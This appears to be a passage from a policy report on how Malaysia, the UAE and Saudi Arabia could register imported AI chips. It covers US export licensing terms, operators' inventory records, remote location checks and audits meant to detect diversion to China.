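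Johari's request depends on the US government knowing who imports the chips, but it may not know this for most past deliveries. Nvidia's chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, and contractors there and elsewhere in Asia put many of them into servers. If a server goes straight from Taiwan to Johor, nobody files an American customs declaration. Before 19 November 2026, most Malaysian buyers also needed no American licence unless they had a Chinese parent company. The Biden administration issued a broader licensing rule in January 2025 that would have covered them, but the Trump administration never enforced it. The lack of customs and licence records is presumably why the investigators of Megaspeed had to ask Nvidia for its sales records.

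Nvidia is therefore the best source of information on the older chips. According to Teoh, it requires its cloud partners to supply some know-your-customer information and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services. The 49 percent limit was a commercial condition and much looser than the new American limit. A partner with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times the number that now requires a licence.

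In October 2025, Nvidia said publicly that its own inquiry into Megaspeed had given it no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its products. By then it had stopped selling to the company. This is not a contradiction, since a supplier may drop a customer as a precaution, but Malaysia could not have learned from the statement that Nvidia was worried. A seller's internal blacklist would be useful to a registry, and MITI should ask for it.

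American law could also limit what Washington shares, because it generally keeps licence applications confidential unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Washington could probably justify giving the names to a partner government that wants to enforce American rules, but it is much less likely to supply them for a public registry.

Singapore's experience is discouraging. Its authorities said in November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from American counterparts in their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies, Teoh reports. The two governments did cooperate to some extent, inspecting a Megaspeed site together that June. American investigators may also have good reasons not to tell a foreign ministry which companies they suspect. A list of all importers would avoid this problem because it would not show which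 ones the investigators were watching.

BIS will be able to supply better data as licence applications and exporters' reports come in. It would be easiest for the exporter to send the Malaysian registry a copy of whatever it sends to BIS, with serial numbers and a delivery address. BIS could make this a condition of the licence. It is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Malaysia should submit one asking for this condition.

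### How an incomplete list would help

Even a partial list from Washington or Nvidia would be valuable, because Malaysia could compare it with what operators declare. Suppose the list contains the serial numbers of 60,000 chips that went to Malaysia, and operators declare 50,000 chips, 40,000 of which are on the list. MITI would then know of 20,000 delivered chips that nobody has declared and 10,000 declared chips of unknown origin, and could ask about each one by serial number.

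The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many chips are on neither list. Operators declared two-thirds of the chips on the foreign list (40,000 of 60,000). If they declared the same share of all chips in the country, the total would be

60,000 × 50,000 ÷ 40,000 = 75,000

The two lists together contain 70,000 different chips, so about 5,000 would be missing from both. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It works only if a chip missing from one list is no more likely to be missing from the other. But smugglers try to stay off both lists, so the true number missing is probably higher.

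### What Malaysia could do without Washington

Malaysia could start identifying the importers now. Customs already has the importer's name on every declaration, so Johari's ignorance is partly due to customs being under the finance ministry rather than MITI. The two ministries could produce a rough list within weeks by searching the declarations for servers with unusually high prices. At $40,000 a chip, a server with eight AI chips costs at least $320,000, many times the price of an ordinary one. The search would miss importers who understated the value, but it would probably catch most of the large legal buyers. The ministries could check the list against Singapore's export declarations for goods bound for Johor.

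An import licence would be the most direct way to find out who brings AI chips into Malaysia from now on. Malaysia's customs law lets the finance minister require licences for particular goods by order, without a new act of parliament. Applicants would give the chips' serial numbers, owner and data center, and would report any later sale. MITI already issues import permits for cars, and critics have long complained that these favour well-connected dealers. To avoid the same complaint about chips, MITI should grant the licence automatically to anyone who fills in the form correctly. It would still need another power to make existing owners declare their chips. The data center law now under consideration could provide that power.

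The United States could offer Malaysia help as well as threats. In an October 2025 letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Tom Cotton called Malaysia a "high-risk transshipment point" but credited its officials with starting to crack down (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). He proposed that American officials help Malaysia screen foreign investors and find out who really owns new data center companies. He also wanted chipmakers to test anti-diversion software on chips bound for Malaysia, and shipments with the software to clear customs faster.

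The ownership screening would address the weakest part of Malaysia's records, since the company register often doesn't trace ownership beyond a foreign parent. The software might show whether a chip is still in Johor, but not who is renting it. The fast lane is the most useful idea for a registry because it would give importers a commercial reason to submit serial numbers in advance. A delay of a few weeks is expensive for a company with an empty data hall.

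Banks could provide another incentive. Banking executives told Teoh that lenders had halted about half of financing deals for planned data centers in Malaysia, and one said no lender would finance a company under American investigation. An operator might find it easier to borrow if it could show a bank a complete registry record that an inspector had recently checked.

Operators nevertheless have one good reason to stay silent. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS made "contestable assertions" in the new rule about whether some earlier rentals to Chinese companies had been legal. A Malaysian operator that relied on the advice of 2009 and 2014 may now worry that US authorities will use a frank declaration to MITI as evidence against it. MITI cannot protect the operator from American law, but it could limit the first declaration to the chips on site and their present users, and state in writing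 what it will pass on to BIS. MITI would learn less about the past, but operators would probably report their current inventory more honestly.

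## The terms the United States set for AI chips in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

From 2023, nearly every advanced AI chip bound for the Emirates or Saudi Arabia needed an American licence, so neither country could import them as quietly as Malaysia did. A licence can carry conditions, such as keeping a log of the chips or letting American inspectors in. The United States used such conditions to impose reporting duties on Gulf companies before either country had a chip registry. In July 2026 it dropped the licence requirement for the largest buyers in the Emirates, which probably ended many of those duties.

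### Microsoft, G42 and the approved data centers

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. G42's past ties to Chinese companies such as Huawei worried American officials, so the deal came with a contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the contract is between the two companies, although both governments had a say in the negotiations, as Chavez (2025) explains in *U.S. AI Statecraft*.

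Microsoft and G42 promised to obey US export law and to guard against diversion. G42 also agreed to know-your-customer checks that would keep out Chinese customers. A joint committee is meant to review compliance with these terms every quarter, and Microsoft can take a dispute to arbitration in London instead of an Emirati court. Neither company has released the agreement, which appears to cover only the cloud that Microsoft runs inside G42's data centers. G42 could therefore have other chips in the same data centers that no such agreement covers.

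In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) allowed approved foreign data centers to receive chips under one standing authorization instead of a license for each order. To qualify, an operator had to satisfy the US departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, approval could involve assurances from the host government, on-site reviews, commitments on physical and computer security, and regular reports. BIS would then list the data center's name and location in its regulations.

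With its inventory logs and twice-yearly reports, the programme is the closest thing to a chip registry that BIS has designed for foreign sites. No one in the Gulf seems to have joined it, at least at first. In October 2025, Chavez looked at four large projects in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia and found no public report that any of them had been approved. BIS publishes its approvals, so probably none had been.

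### The Diffusion Rule and what is left of the programme

Three months after the programme began, the Biden administration made it part of a much broader set of controls, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule required a licence for advanced AI chips almost everywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. It also set a quota for each country in the middle tier, which included the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Each could import chips with a combined 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s, not counting those for approved data centers. To apply the quotas, BIS would have had to keep a running total for each country. This would have given Washington a crude national registry for much of the world, though it would have counted only deliveries.

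Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to GAO. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that BIS promised a replacement only "in the future".

For the next year and a half the rule remained formally in place but had no force, and companies were unsure which older duties had survived. Some asked whether chips for the foreign branches of Chinese companies still needed a licence, a requirement that dated from November 2023. BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that they did, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Even exporters with expensive lawyers needed a year to find out what the law was, so a ministry in Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur had little hope of basing its own reporting rules on it.

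The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access by Chinese companies. The approved data center programme probably survives in its original form. BIS had created it in a separate rule, and the Diffusion Rule only revised it, for instance by adding baseline security duties that were to apply from 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The November rule amends the part of the regulations that contains the programme, presumably to remove those revisions.

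But the programme has lost much of its appeal. Data center operators accepted inspections and reporting requirements to avoid applying for licences, and the biggest operators in the Emirates can now avoid licences without accepting either.

### What the 2025 deals made public

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments launched the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, the framework for the Stargate campus. The Emirates promised in general terms to adopt security rules compatible with American ones. Five months later, Chavez found that the details and any means of enforcing them were still unsettled. Under a preliminary deal, the Emirates could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with 100,000 going to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centers in the country. The licences were expected to ban Chinese technology and staff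 and to require logs, audits and access for American inspectors.

At that rate an Emirati registry would have to add about 2,000 chips every working day, four-fifths of them belonging to American companies.

Saudi Arabia's deals that month were between companies. Amazon and Humain planned to invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone", where Amazon would run the servers. Nvidia agreed to sell Humain a first batch of 18,000 chips, which Humain would run itself. Neither project was known to have an agreement like Microsoft's with G42, and the American and Saudi governments had announced no framework like the Emirati one. Oversight therefore depended on ordinary American export law, Saudi rules and the companies' own procedures.

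On 19 November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. At two kilowatts a chip, each allotment needs about 70 megawatts, a small part of what either company plans to build. It was still a large concession by the standards of ten months earlier. Even at the 36,000 TPP of the older B200, each company's chips would come to

35,000 × 36,000 = 1,260,000,000 TPP

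A single company could now buy about 60 percent more computing power than the Diffusion Rule's basic three-year quota for its whole country.

The Commerce Department disclosed only that the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Mohammed Soliman quoted that phrase and urged the department to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and data center builders would know what to expect. Publishing them would also let Gulf officials ask companies for the same data in the same format.

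The public does not know whether the reports list serial numbers or cover broken chips, how often the companies must file them, or whether Americans may inspect a site without notice. The limits on who may rent the chips are also secret. Publishing a blank reporting form would not help an attacker, though it makes sense to keep a data center's defenses secret, especially after the Iranian attacks of 2026.

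### Who gets chips without a licence

BIS changed the terms for the Emirates again on 10 July 2026. Its rule, published in the Federal Register, keeps a licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to the country but exempts a list of approved recipients.

The list includes Emirati government agencies, among them the defence ministry and the armed forces, as well as G42 and its cloud company, Core42. The rest are the American companies Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, and their subsidiaries.

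Everyone else still needs a licence, including the state's own corporations and contractors, which the exemption for government agencies does not cover. The state-backed investment company MGX needs licences too, but BIS intends to "favorably review" applications that involve it. Any company with operations in the Emirates can ask to join the list. BIS considers the company's "compliance capabilities and track record", and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

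This test is looser than the one for approved data centers. The departments of Defense and Energy have no formal say, and the rule does not mention inspections or assurances from the host government. The new list also approves companies instead of particular sites, which the old programme approved, and its address column is blank for G42 and Core42.

The exemption applies only if the company that receives the chips and every end user are on the list, according to Skadden lawyers Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*. The entries for the American companies cover all their subsidiaries. G42's entry covers only the holding company and G42 Cloud Technology, so Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that probably builds the Stargate data halls, is not on the list. That may not matter while Khazna is only the landlord, but if G42 transferred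 ownership of the chips to Khazna, the transfer could need a licence. G42 therefore needs to know which of its companies holds each chip, and a registry that recorded only "G42" would not show a breach.

The exemption for G42 and Core42 lasts only 270 days. If they have not become American companies by 6 April 2027, they must apply for approval as other companies do. (Egan and colleagues give the date as 10 April, but the rule gives 6 April.) A note to the list is stricter and ends the exemption automatically on that day unless BIS announces otherwise.

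BIS does not explain in the rule what would make G42 American. In July, G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). A minority sale would probably not be enough, since BIS usually judges a company's nationality by its headquarters and ultimate parent. If G42 moved its headquarters to the United States, American companies could own nearly all the chips in the Emirates not held by the government, and an Emirati registry would mostly list foreign-owned chips.

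### Reporting duties after the licence has gone

The reporting requirements of November 2025 were a condition of permission to export. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, the conditions of a licence normally stop binding the exporter and the foreign buyer once the goods shipped under it could be exported without one. From 10 July 2026, G42 was therefore probably free to stop reporting, even on chips it had already received, unless it had also made its promises in a separate agreement.

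Such an agreement may exist, because the May 2025 partnership could contain reporting duties and Microsoft's contract with G42 does not depend on a licence requirement. But neither text is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone in Washington still receives a regular count of G42's chips.

Exporters must still keep their records for five years, and valuable goods that leave the United States still need an electronic export filing. These requirements cover shipments but not what happens afterwards. When a server went straight from Taiwan to G42 under a licence, BIS had at least the application, but now it may have no document unless it asks Nvidia.

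The exemption also leaves BIS's end-use rules in force, including the limit, introduced in November 2026, on renting chips to Chinese companies. G42 therefore still has to know who its customers are, but it does not have to send anyone routine reports about them.

BIS expected the July rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year, which would save companies a total of 25 hours of work and $950. The estimate covers only the time spent filling in forms. It leaves out the cost of obeying the licence conditions, which was presumably much higher for G42, and the value of the information the government would lose.

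The terms that apply to G42's chips depend on when they were delivered. Chips delivered before July 2026 came with reporting conditions that have probably lapsed. Those delivered since then came with none, and chips delivered after 6 April 2027 may need licences again. An Emirati registry should record the terms each chip arrived under, because these could differ even between identical servers in the same rack.

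The exemption for the Emirati armed forces leaves the largest gap in accounting for the chips. BIS no longer reviews their purchases in advance, and a civilian registry office is unlikely to be allowed into their data halls. Unless the military keeps its own inventory and shares the totals, nobody outside it will know how many chips it has.

### Saudi Arabia still needs licences

Saudi Arabia apparently has no counterpart to the Emirati rule. It remains in Country Group D:4, which BIS reserves for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. BIS removed the Emirates from that group in July. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule restored the licence requirement for advanced chips going to the group. Humain must therefore keep applying for licences.

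Humain wants far more chips than it has permission to buy. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that on the day of the 2025 approval, which covered 35,000 chips, Humain said it planned to purchase 600,000 from Nvidia. That would require another 17 approvals of the same size. In October 2026 the company announced a smaller plan with Nvidia for about 27,000 processors and up to 84 megawatts, starting in the last quarter of the year, with large deployments from mid-2027. This would fit within the existing approval if Humain had not already used much of it.

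The Saudi arrangement is slower and more burdensome for the buyer, but it makes the chips easier to account for. Each time Humain wants more chips, American officials can ask where the last batch went and refuse the next one if the answer doesn't satisfy them. They have given up this leverage over G42, at least until April.

Record-keeping does not seem to explain why the United States set different terms for the two countries. BIS published no evidence that the Emirates could account for its chips, and justified the rule partly by citing military and investment ties. If Saudi officials conclude that they can get the same treatment by investing more, they will have little reason to pay for a registry.

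### Who files the reports and who reads them

The table shows where the information goes under each set of terms, as far as anyone has made it public.

| Terms | Who reports | Who receives the information | Does the host government see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, 2024 | Microsoft and G42 | The companies' joint committee | It has no known right to |
| Approved data center programme, 2024 | The operator | BIS | Not automatically, though it may have to give BIS assurances |
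| Approvals for G42 and Humain, 2025 | Probably the two companies | Presumably the US Commerce Department | Unknown |
| Licence-free shipments to the Emirates, since July 2026 | The exporter, if the goods leave from the United States | US customs and trade officials | No |
| Licences for Saudi buyers and for Emirati buyers not on the list | The exporter or another applicant | BIS | Not automatically |

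None of the published terms requires anyone to send the host government a list of chips.

Both governments can probably find out a good deal about their chips. The Emirati national security adviser controls G42 and the Saudi crown prince chairs Humain, so either man could get a chip count from his company the same day. But a private answer would leave no record that a customs officer or foreign inspector could check, and it would come from the people who run the company.

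Reporting by American operators is a bigger gap. If the preliminary deal holds, these companies will own most of the chips that enter the Emirates. Because no Emirati official chairs an operator such as Microsoft, the Emirates would have to require reports by law. Its licensing office could do this through import permits, which would apply even if the United States did not require an export licence.

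### Do such terms build local capacity?

Outside pressure helped to produce the Emirates' trade control law and its nuclear regulator, so chip licences might have a similar effect. Chavez thinks the Gulf deals could become models for American partnerships elsewhere if they are carried out well, because they build security and accountability into the data centers from the start. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues that the July rule will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His company gained more from the rule than almost any other, so his opinion is weak evidence, but G42 has had to learn to screen customers and satisfy foreign auditors.

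That experience is inside G42, however. The chip terms mostly bind companies, unlike the conditions for buying reactors, which bound the Emirati state. G42 had to hire compliance staff to meet the chip terms, but no ministry had to hire a chip inspector. The American terms have replaced local capacity more than they have built it, because the US government received the reports and an Emirati official could reasonably think that someone else was already counting the chips.

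Relying on the exporter's records has worked poorly before. In 1993 the US government tried to trace an estimated 17,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that it had sent abroad over several decades, and it could verify the location of only 1,160 kilograms. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the government still could not fully account for its nuclear material overseas, because its agreements did not require partner countries to regularly report their inventories, even though those countries had records of the material.

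The terms for exporters can also change quickly. G42 needed a licence in November 2025 and no longer needed one eight months later. The July 2026 rule took effect four days before its official publication. American law exempts such rules from the usual public comment period, so another administration could reverse this one just as fast.

The politics around the rule make a reversal more likely, because a future administration that saw the rule as a favour might well review it. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren called on the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found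 it unclear what the United States had received in return.

Soliman told Hancock that the Gulf deals rest on agreements between governments and should survive the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts and focus more on end-use checks. Even if both are right about the sales, the reporting duties could still disappear, as G42's seem to have done while its access to chips improved.

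So the American terms are unlikely to produce a registry unless the host state copies them into its own law. The Emirates has a good opportunity to do this before April 2027. G42 presumably still has the forms, logs and staff it needed for its licences, and it may soon have to prove its track record to BIS. The Emirati licensing office could require G42 to file the same reports with it every six months, then extend the duty to Microsoft and the others. G42 would have a reason to cooperate if it could attach the office's record to its application, where BIS would see it.

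Saudi Arabia could ask for a simpler change. Each time BIS approves chips for Humain, it could add a condition that a copy of every report go to the Saudi communications regulator. Humain would not have to write any new reports. If the United States later dropped the licence requirement, the regulator would already have a list of the chips and could order Humain to keep it up to date.

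## Relying on data center operators' own inventory records

If the Saudi regulator ever gets copies of Humain's reports, the figures will come from Humain's own inventory system. Much of the data in a state's first chip registry would come from such systems, because only the operators handle the machines every day. Large operators keep good records because their servers are expensive. But a ministry with few engineers may not notice when the records are wrong.

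### From the loading dock to the shredder

An operator's first record of a server is the purchase order, which gives the model, quantity, price and delivery address. The manufacturer supplies a file of serial numbers, and staff at the loading dock scan each server's barcode against it. They rarely open the case, so until someone switches the machine on, the operator relies entirely on what the manufacturer has said about which chips are inside.

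Technicians then install the server and record its hall, row and rack. Once the server is running, software can read the chips' serial numbers from the hardware, and it monitors the machine's temperature, power use and errors. When a chip fails, a technician opens a repair ticket, swaps the part, enters the new serial number and sends the old part back to the manufacturer. After several years the operator sells the server or sends it to a recycler, who returns a certificate of destruction.

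Amazon says publicly that its data center inventory system stores the owner, location, status and maintenance history of each item, and that staff scan equipment after buying it. Google says in a security paper for cloud customers that it tracks equipment with barcodes and asset tags from purchase to destruction, and uses metal detectors and cameras to stop anyone from carrying it out. The disposal rules are strictest for storage drives, which hold customers' data. An AI chip's memory is erased when the power is off, so an operator has less reason to track an old chip until it is destroyed. The operator may well sell the chip instead, and smugglers want used H100s as well as new ones.

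Accounting firms audit the large cloud companies' inventory systems, usually for a SOC 2 report. The auditor tests whether the company follows its own security procedures, for instance by checking the paperwork for a sample of equipment. The company pays the auditor and normally shows the full report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential. A clean report is good evidence that the company has a working inventory system, but it does not certify how many AI chips the company has in a particular country, such as Malaysia.

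### Spares, subtenants and other gaps

Operators keep their best records on faults, and a company that logs them in detail knows which of its chips were working the day before. Meta, for example, logged 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, and traced more than half of them to the chips or their memory.

It knows less about chips that are not plugged in. Take the imaginary data center with 44,600 chips on its books. If 5 percent fail each year, about 43 fail each week. If a replacement takes six weeks to arrive, the number out of service at any moment is

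43 × 6 = 258

The earlier count at this data center came up 250 chips short. A thief could hide a loss of that size by marking all the missing chips as "in repair". A registry should ask for separate lists of spares and repairs, with a shelf number or a courier's receipt for each chip, and inspectors should check that the shelved chips are there.

Avellar and Grunewald distinguish between verifying where chips are, who has them and what they are used for. Operators' records are a good source for where chips are. They are less complete on who has them, because an operator knows who pays the bill but may not know whether that customer rents the chips to someone else, or who owns the customer. Tracing ownership can take an investigation. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, mapped the corporate structure behind a single $4.6 billion chip importer, and a data center's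 billing department will not do that for every customer. As for what chips are used for, the operator of a rented server can usually see how heavily the chips are being used but not what the customer is computing.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Nvidia's optional Fleet Intelligence service, introduced in 2025, automates some of this record-keeping. The operator installs a small program on each server, and the program sends an inventory of the chips and their condition to Nvidia's cloud service. The program can read data but cannot change any settings. Its source code is public, so a registry's engineers could check what it collects.

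The most useful feature for a registry is a daily integrity check. Each chip measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result with a certificate stored on the chip. A server at Nvidia then compares the result with the expected values. A dummy server with a copied label could not pass, so the check would have defeated the Super Micro defendants' alleged trick. However, the check works only on the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin, and not on H100s, which Malaysia probably has in large numbers.

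To find out where a chip is, the software times its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 200 kilometres of that server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying the response, but cannot make it look closer unless someone has extracted the chip's secret key.

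Passing this location check is good evidence that a chip has not gone to China, but the check is much too coarse for a national registry. The 200-kilometre circle around Singapore also includes Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia, so a chip that passes could belong in any of the three countries' registries. A chip that does not respond may be in Shenzhen or may be stored as a spare.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, outside the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Suppliers seem willing to comply. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that an executive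 at one with its regional hub in Malaysia said his company would promise to install the tool if that helped customers get approved for chips.

The tool still covers only just over 100,000 chips worldwide, roughly as many as the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could power. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A company that buys its servers second-hand also has no partner status to lose.

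CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published the most careful public assessment of such methods, *Tracking AI Chips*, in September 2026. *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that timing checks, backed by physical inspections when results are suspicious, are more robust than inventory software, video inspections or having operators mail in their chips. It predicts that the checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a significant but feasible cost, and warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia has such a conflict because any diverted chip it reports is one it sold.

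The US Congress may soon require some form of checking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to be trackable through inspections, company attestations or location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, one of its members, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing, so the evidence for this is Foster's account.

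By July, senators planned to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach three such bills. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law. The version that a House committee passed in March would then give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

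Neither the act nor Nvidia's programme would automatically give a host state any data. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, stresses that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This may reassure people who worry about surveillance, but it means the Malaysian trade ministry would have to require operators to send it the data. Operators that use Fleet Intelligence should be able to comply easily, because the service produces inventory reports they can download and forward.

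### What G42's monitoring system would report

G42 plans the most ambitious operator-run system in any of the host states. In February 2026 it announced its "intent to develop and implement" a system for monitoring the American chips in its data centers. The system would continuously show where each chip was, who controlled it and whether its use was authorised. G42 offered it as a model for other members of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains.

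The system would also use cryptography to record computing work down to the level of "tokens", the fragments of words that language models read and write. G42 has given few details, but the system would presumably keep a signed tally of the tokens each customer's programs process, so that nobody could alter it undetected. Such a tally could show that a customer who had rented chips for a small chatbot was using far more computing power than the chatbot would need. It would not reveal what the text was about, and it might be of little use where a customer trains its own model on rented servers and G42 never sees the tokens.

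G42 already had much of the monitoring in place. It collects data on everything that happens inside its data centers and can detect jumps in computing that suggest a customer is building a very large model, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). It also screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not allow Chinese nationals to work there. Chavez notes that G42 promised to check its business partners against the US government's consolidated list of restricted companies and people.

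It is much less clear who outside the company receives the results. G42 promised "structured engagement channels with relevant regulatory authorities" but did not name an authority or an outside auditor, or give a reporting schedule. Both governments guided the design of the secure environment where the chips run.

Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, said G42's monitoring approach could be "unprecedented" and give policymakers confidence that nobody could divert the chips or misuse the clusters, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026). He was praising a plan, so his remark is weak evidence of how well the system works.

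Researchers from CSIS, a Washington think tank, toured a G42 data center, where G42 and Microsoft told them that its security matched typical American commercial standards. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* reports that they found no evidence to dispute this, but raises the question of whether commercial standards are good enough against hostile states. Visitors can judge physical security on a tour, but they can't count thousands of chips.

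The UAE's national security adviser can see whatever he likes at G42, but no public rule gives the country's trade control office access to the company's inventory system or lets its staff check the records against the chips in the data hall. The office would therefore have no way to verify a report from G42.

Cryptography does not solve this problem. A digital signature shows who made a record and that nobody has changed it since, but the record could have been false from the start, and a chip that nobody enrolled has no record. If G42 holds the keys and runs the servers that check location, the office has to trust G42 as much as it would if G42 kept the inventory in a spreadsheet.

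The office could cheaply gain some independence from G42 by running a few timing servers of its own in Abu Dhabi and asking Nvidia directly for the results of its integrity checks. It could also store a copy of G42's inventory every night, so that G42 could not rewrite last month's entries undetected after an inspector asked about them.

### Why start from the operator's books

Nuclear authorities also begin with the operator's records, as the UAE's regulator, FANR, does at the Barakah plant. A ministry that built its own tracking system for chips would probably lose two years and still need the operator's technicians to scan the barcodes.

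Operators also have their own reasons to keep accurate records. A lender that accepts servers as collateral wants to know they exist, and a manufacturer may refuse to replace a faulty chip if its serial number does not match the sales record. A company with accurate records also notices employee theft sooner.

But these controls are meant to protect the company from its employees, and they don't help the state when the company itself is dishonest. If the owner of a small cloud company decides to sell 500 chips to a buyer in China, the state can't rely on the inventory to show the sale, because the staff who update it work for the owner.

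A regulator that cannot question operators' inventory records can only pass them on, which can be worse than having no registry. If a ministry forwards an operator's figures to Washington under its own letterhead, American officials may trust them more and send their inspectors elsewhere, even though the figures are no more accurate.

### Boeing and the FAA

Aircraft certification shows how relying on a company can go wrong even in a rich country. US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate much of the certification work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked under this arrangement, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50.

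Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. Late in development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful as originally designed, but the FAA engineers responsible for safety did not fully understand the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS reacted to false readings from a single sensor, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

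An international panel that reviewed the certification in 2019 included experts from the Emirates, Indonesia and Brazil. It concluded that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and therefore could not independently assess what Boeing proposed. Boeing had spread the information over several documents, and the panel saw signs that Boeing employees were under undue pressure when they did the FAA's work. In 2021 Boeing admitted to US prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

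Other countries had largely accepted the American certificate, so they inherited its weakness. Indonesia's regulator relied on the FAA, which relied on Boeing, and the first aircraft to crash was Indonesian. A chip registry could have a similar weakness if BIS relied on a ministry that relied on an operator.

Delegation was only part of the problem. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer, and it could not have hired enough engineers to replace them. The FAA failed because the company changed the design after the agency had formed its view, and too few officials were in a position to notice. Similarly, a data center operator could file an honest first declaration of its chips and then fail to report that half the hall has a new tenant.

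Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated work and by protecting them from interference. A registry could copy this by having each operator name one employee who signs its reports and may contact the registry without asking a manager.

Chips are easier to check than flight software, because a customs officer can see whether a server is in its rack, while judging the software takes years of training. But a missing chip does not cause a plane crash, so an error in the operator's records may never be discovered if nobody looks.

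### The least a registry should ask for

All operators should report in the same fixed format. For each chip, the report should give its identity, owner, hall, tenant, status (running, spare, in repair or retired) and the date its status last changed. The date matters because a chip that has been "in repair" for nine months needs an explanation.

The ministry also needs the right to see the raw data behind the report. It could name 50 chips and ask for their polling logs, repair tickets and delivery scans within two days. Forging matching records in several systems for chips the ministry has chosen is much harder than typing a false total into a form.

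An independent auditor should examine each large operator's inventory every year. The operator can pay, but the ministry should choose the firm and receive the full report. If a cloud company already has a SOC 2 audit, its usual auditor could do some of the preliminary work, and the ministry's auditor could focus on counting the chips in that country.

Neither logs nor audits can replace surprise counts. The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act lists "periodic" on-site audits as one acceptable method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice. She writes as a layperson, but the history of staged inspections supports her. Inspectors should bring a list of serial numbers drawn that morning, with the sample size based on the smallest loss the ministry wants to detect. They should also choose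 a few racks to open and scan everything inside to check for unlisted chips.

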